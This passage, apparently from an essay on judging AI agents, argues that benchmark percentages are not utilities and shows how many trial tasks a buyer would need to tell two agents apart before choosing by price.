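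Epoch's percentages aren't utilities either. If work below an employee's standard is worthless, none of the six models is worth using for these tasks, because none met that standard. But if a person can repair the result with effort proportional to what is missing, a model that scored 65% would leave 35 points of work, and one that scored 80% would leave 20, a little more than half as much. That lead would be worth a good deal, minus the difference in price.

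A buyer can compare two agents with a small trial on their own tasks if the gap between the agents is large. Suppose both agents try the same tasks, and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 30 points across tasks. An average gap of 15 points then reaches two standard errors after 16 tasks. A gap of 2 points would take 900 tasks, so a buyer who sees no clear difference after a few dozen tasks can reasonably choose by price.
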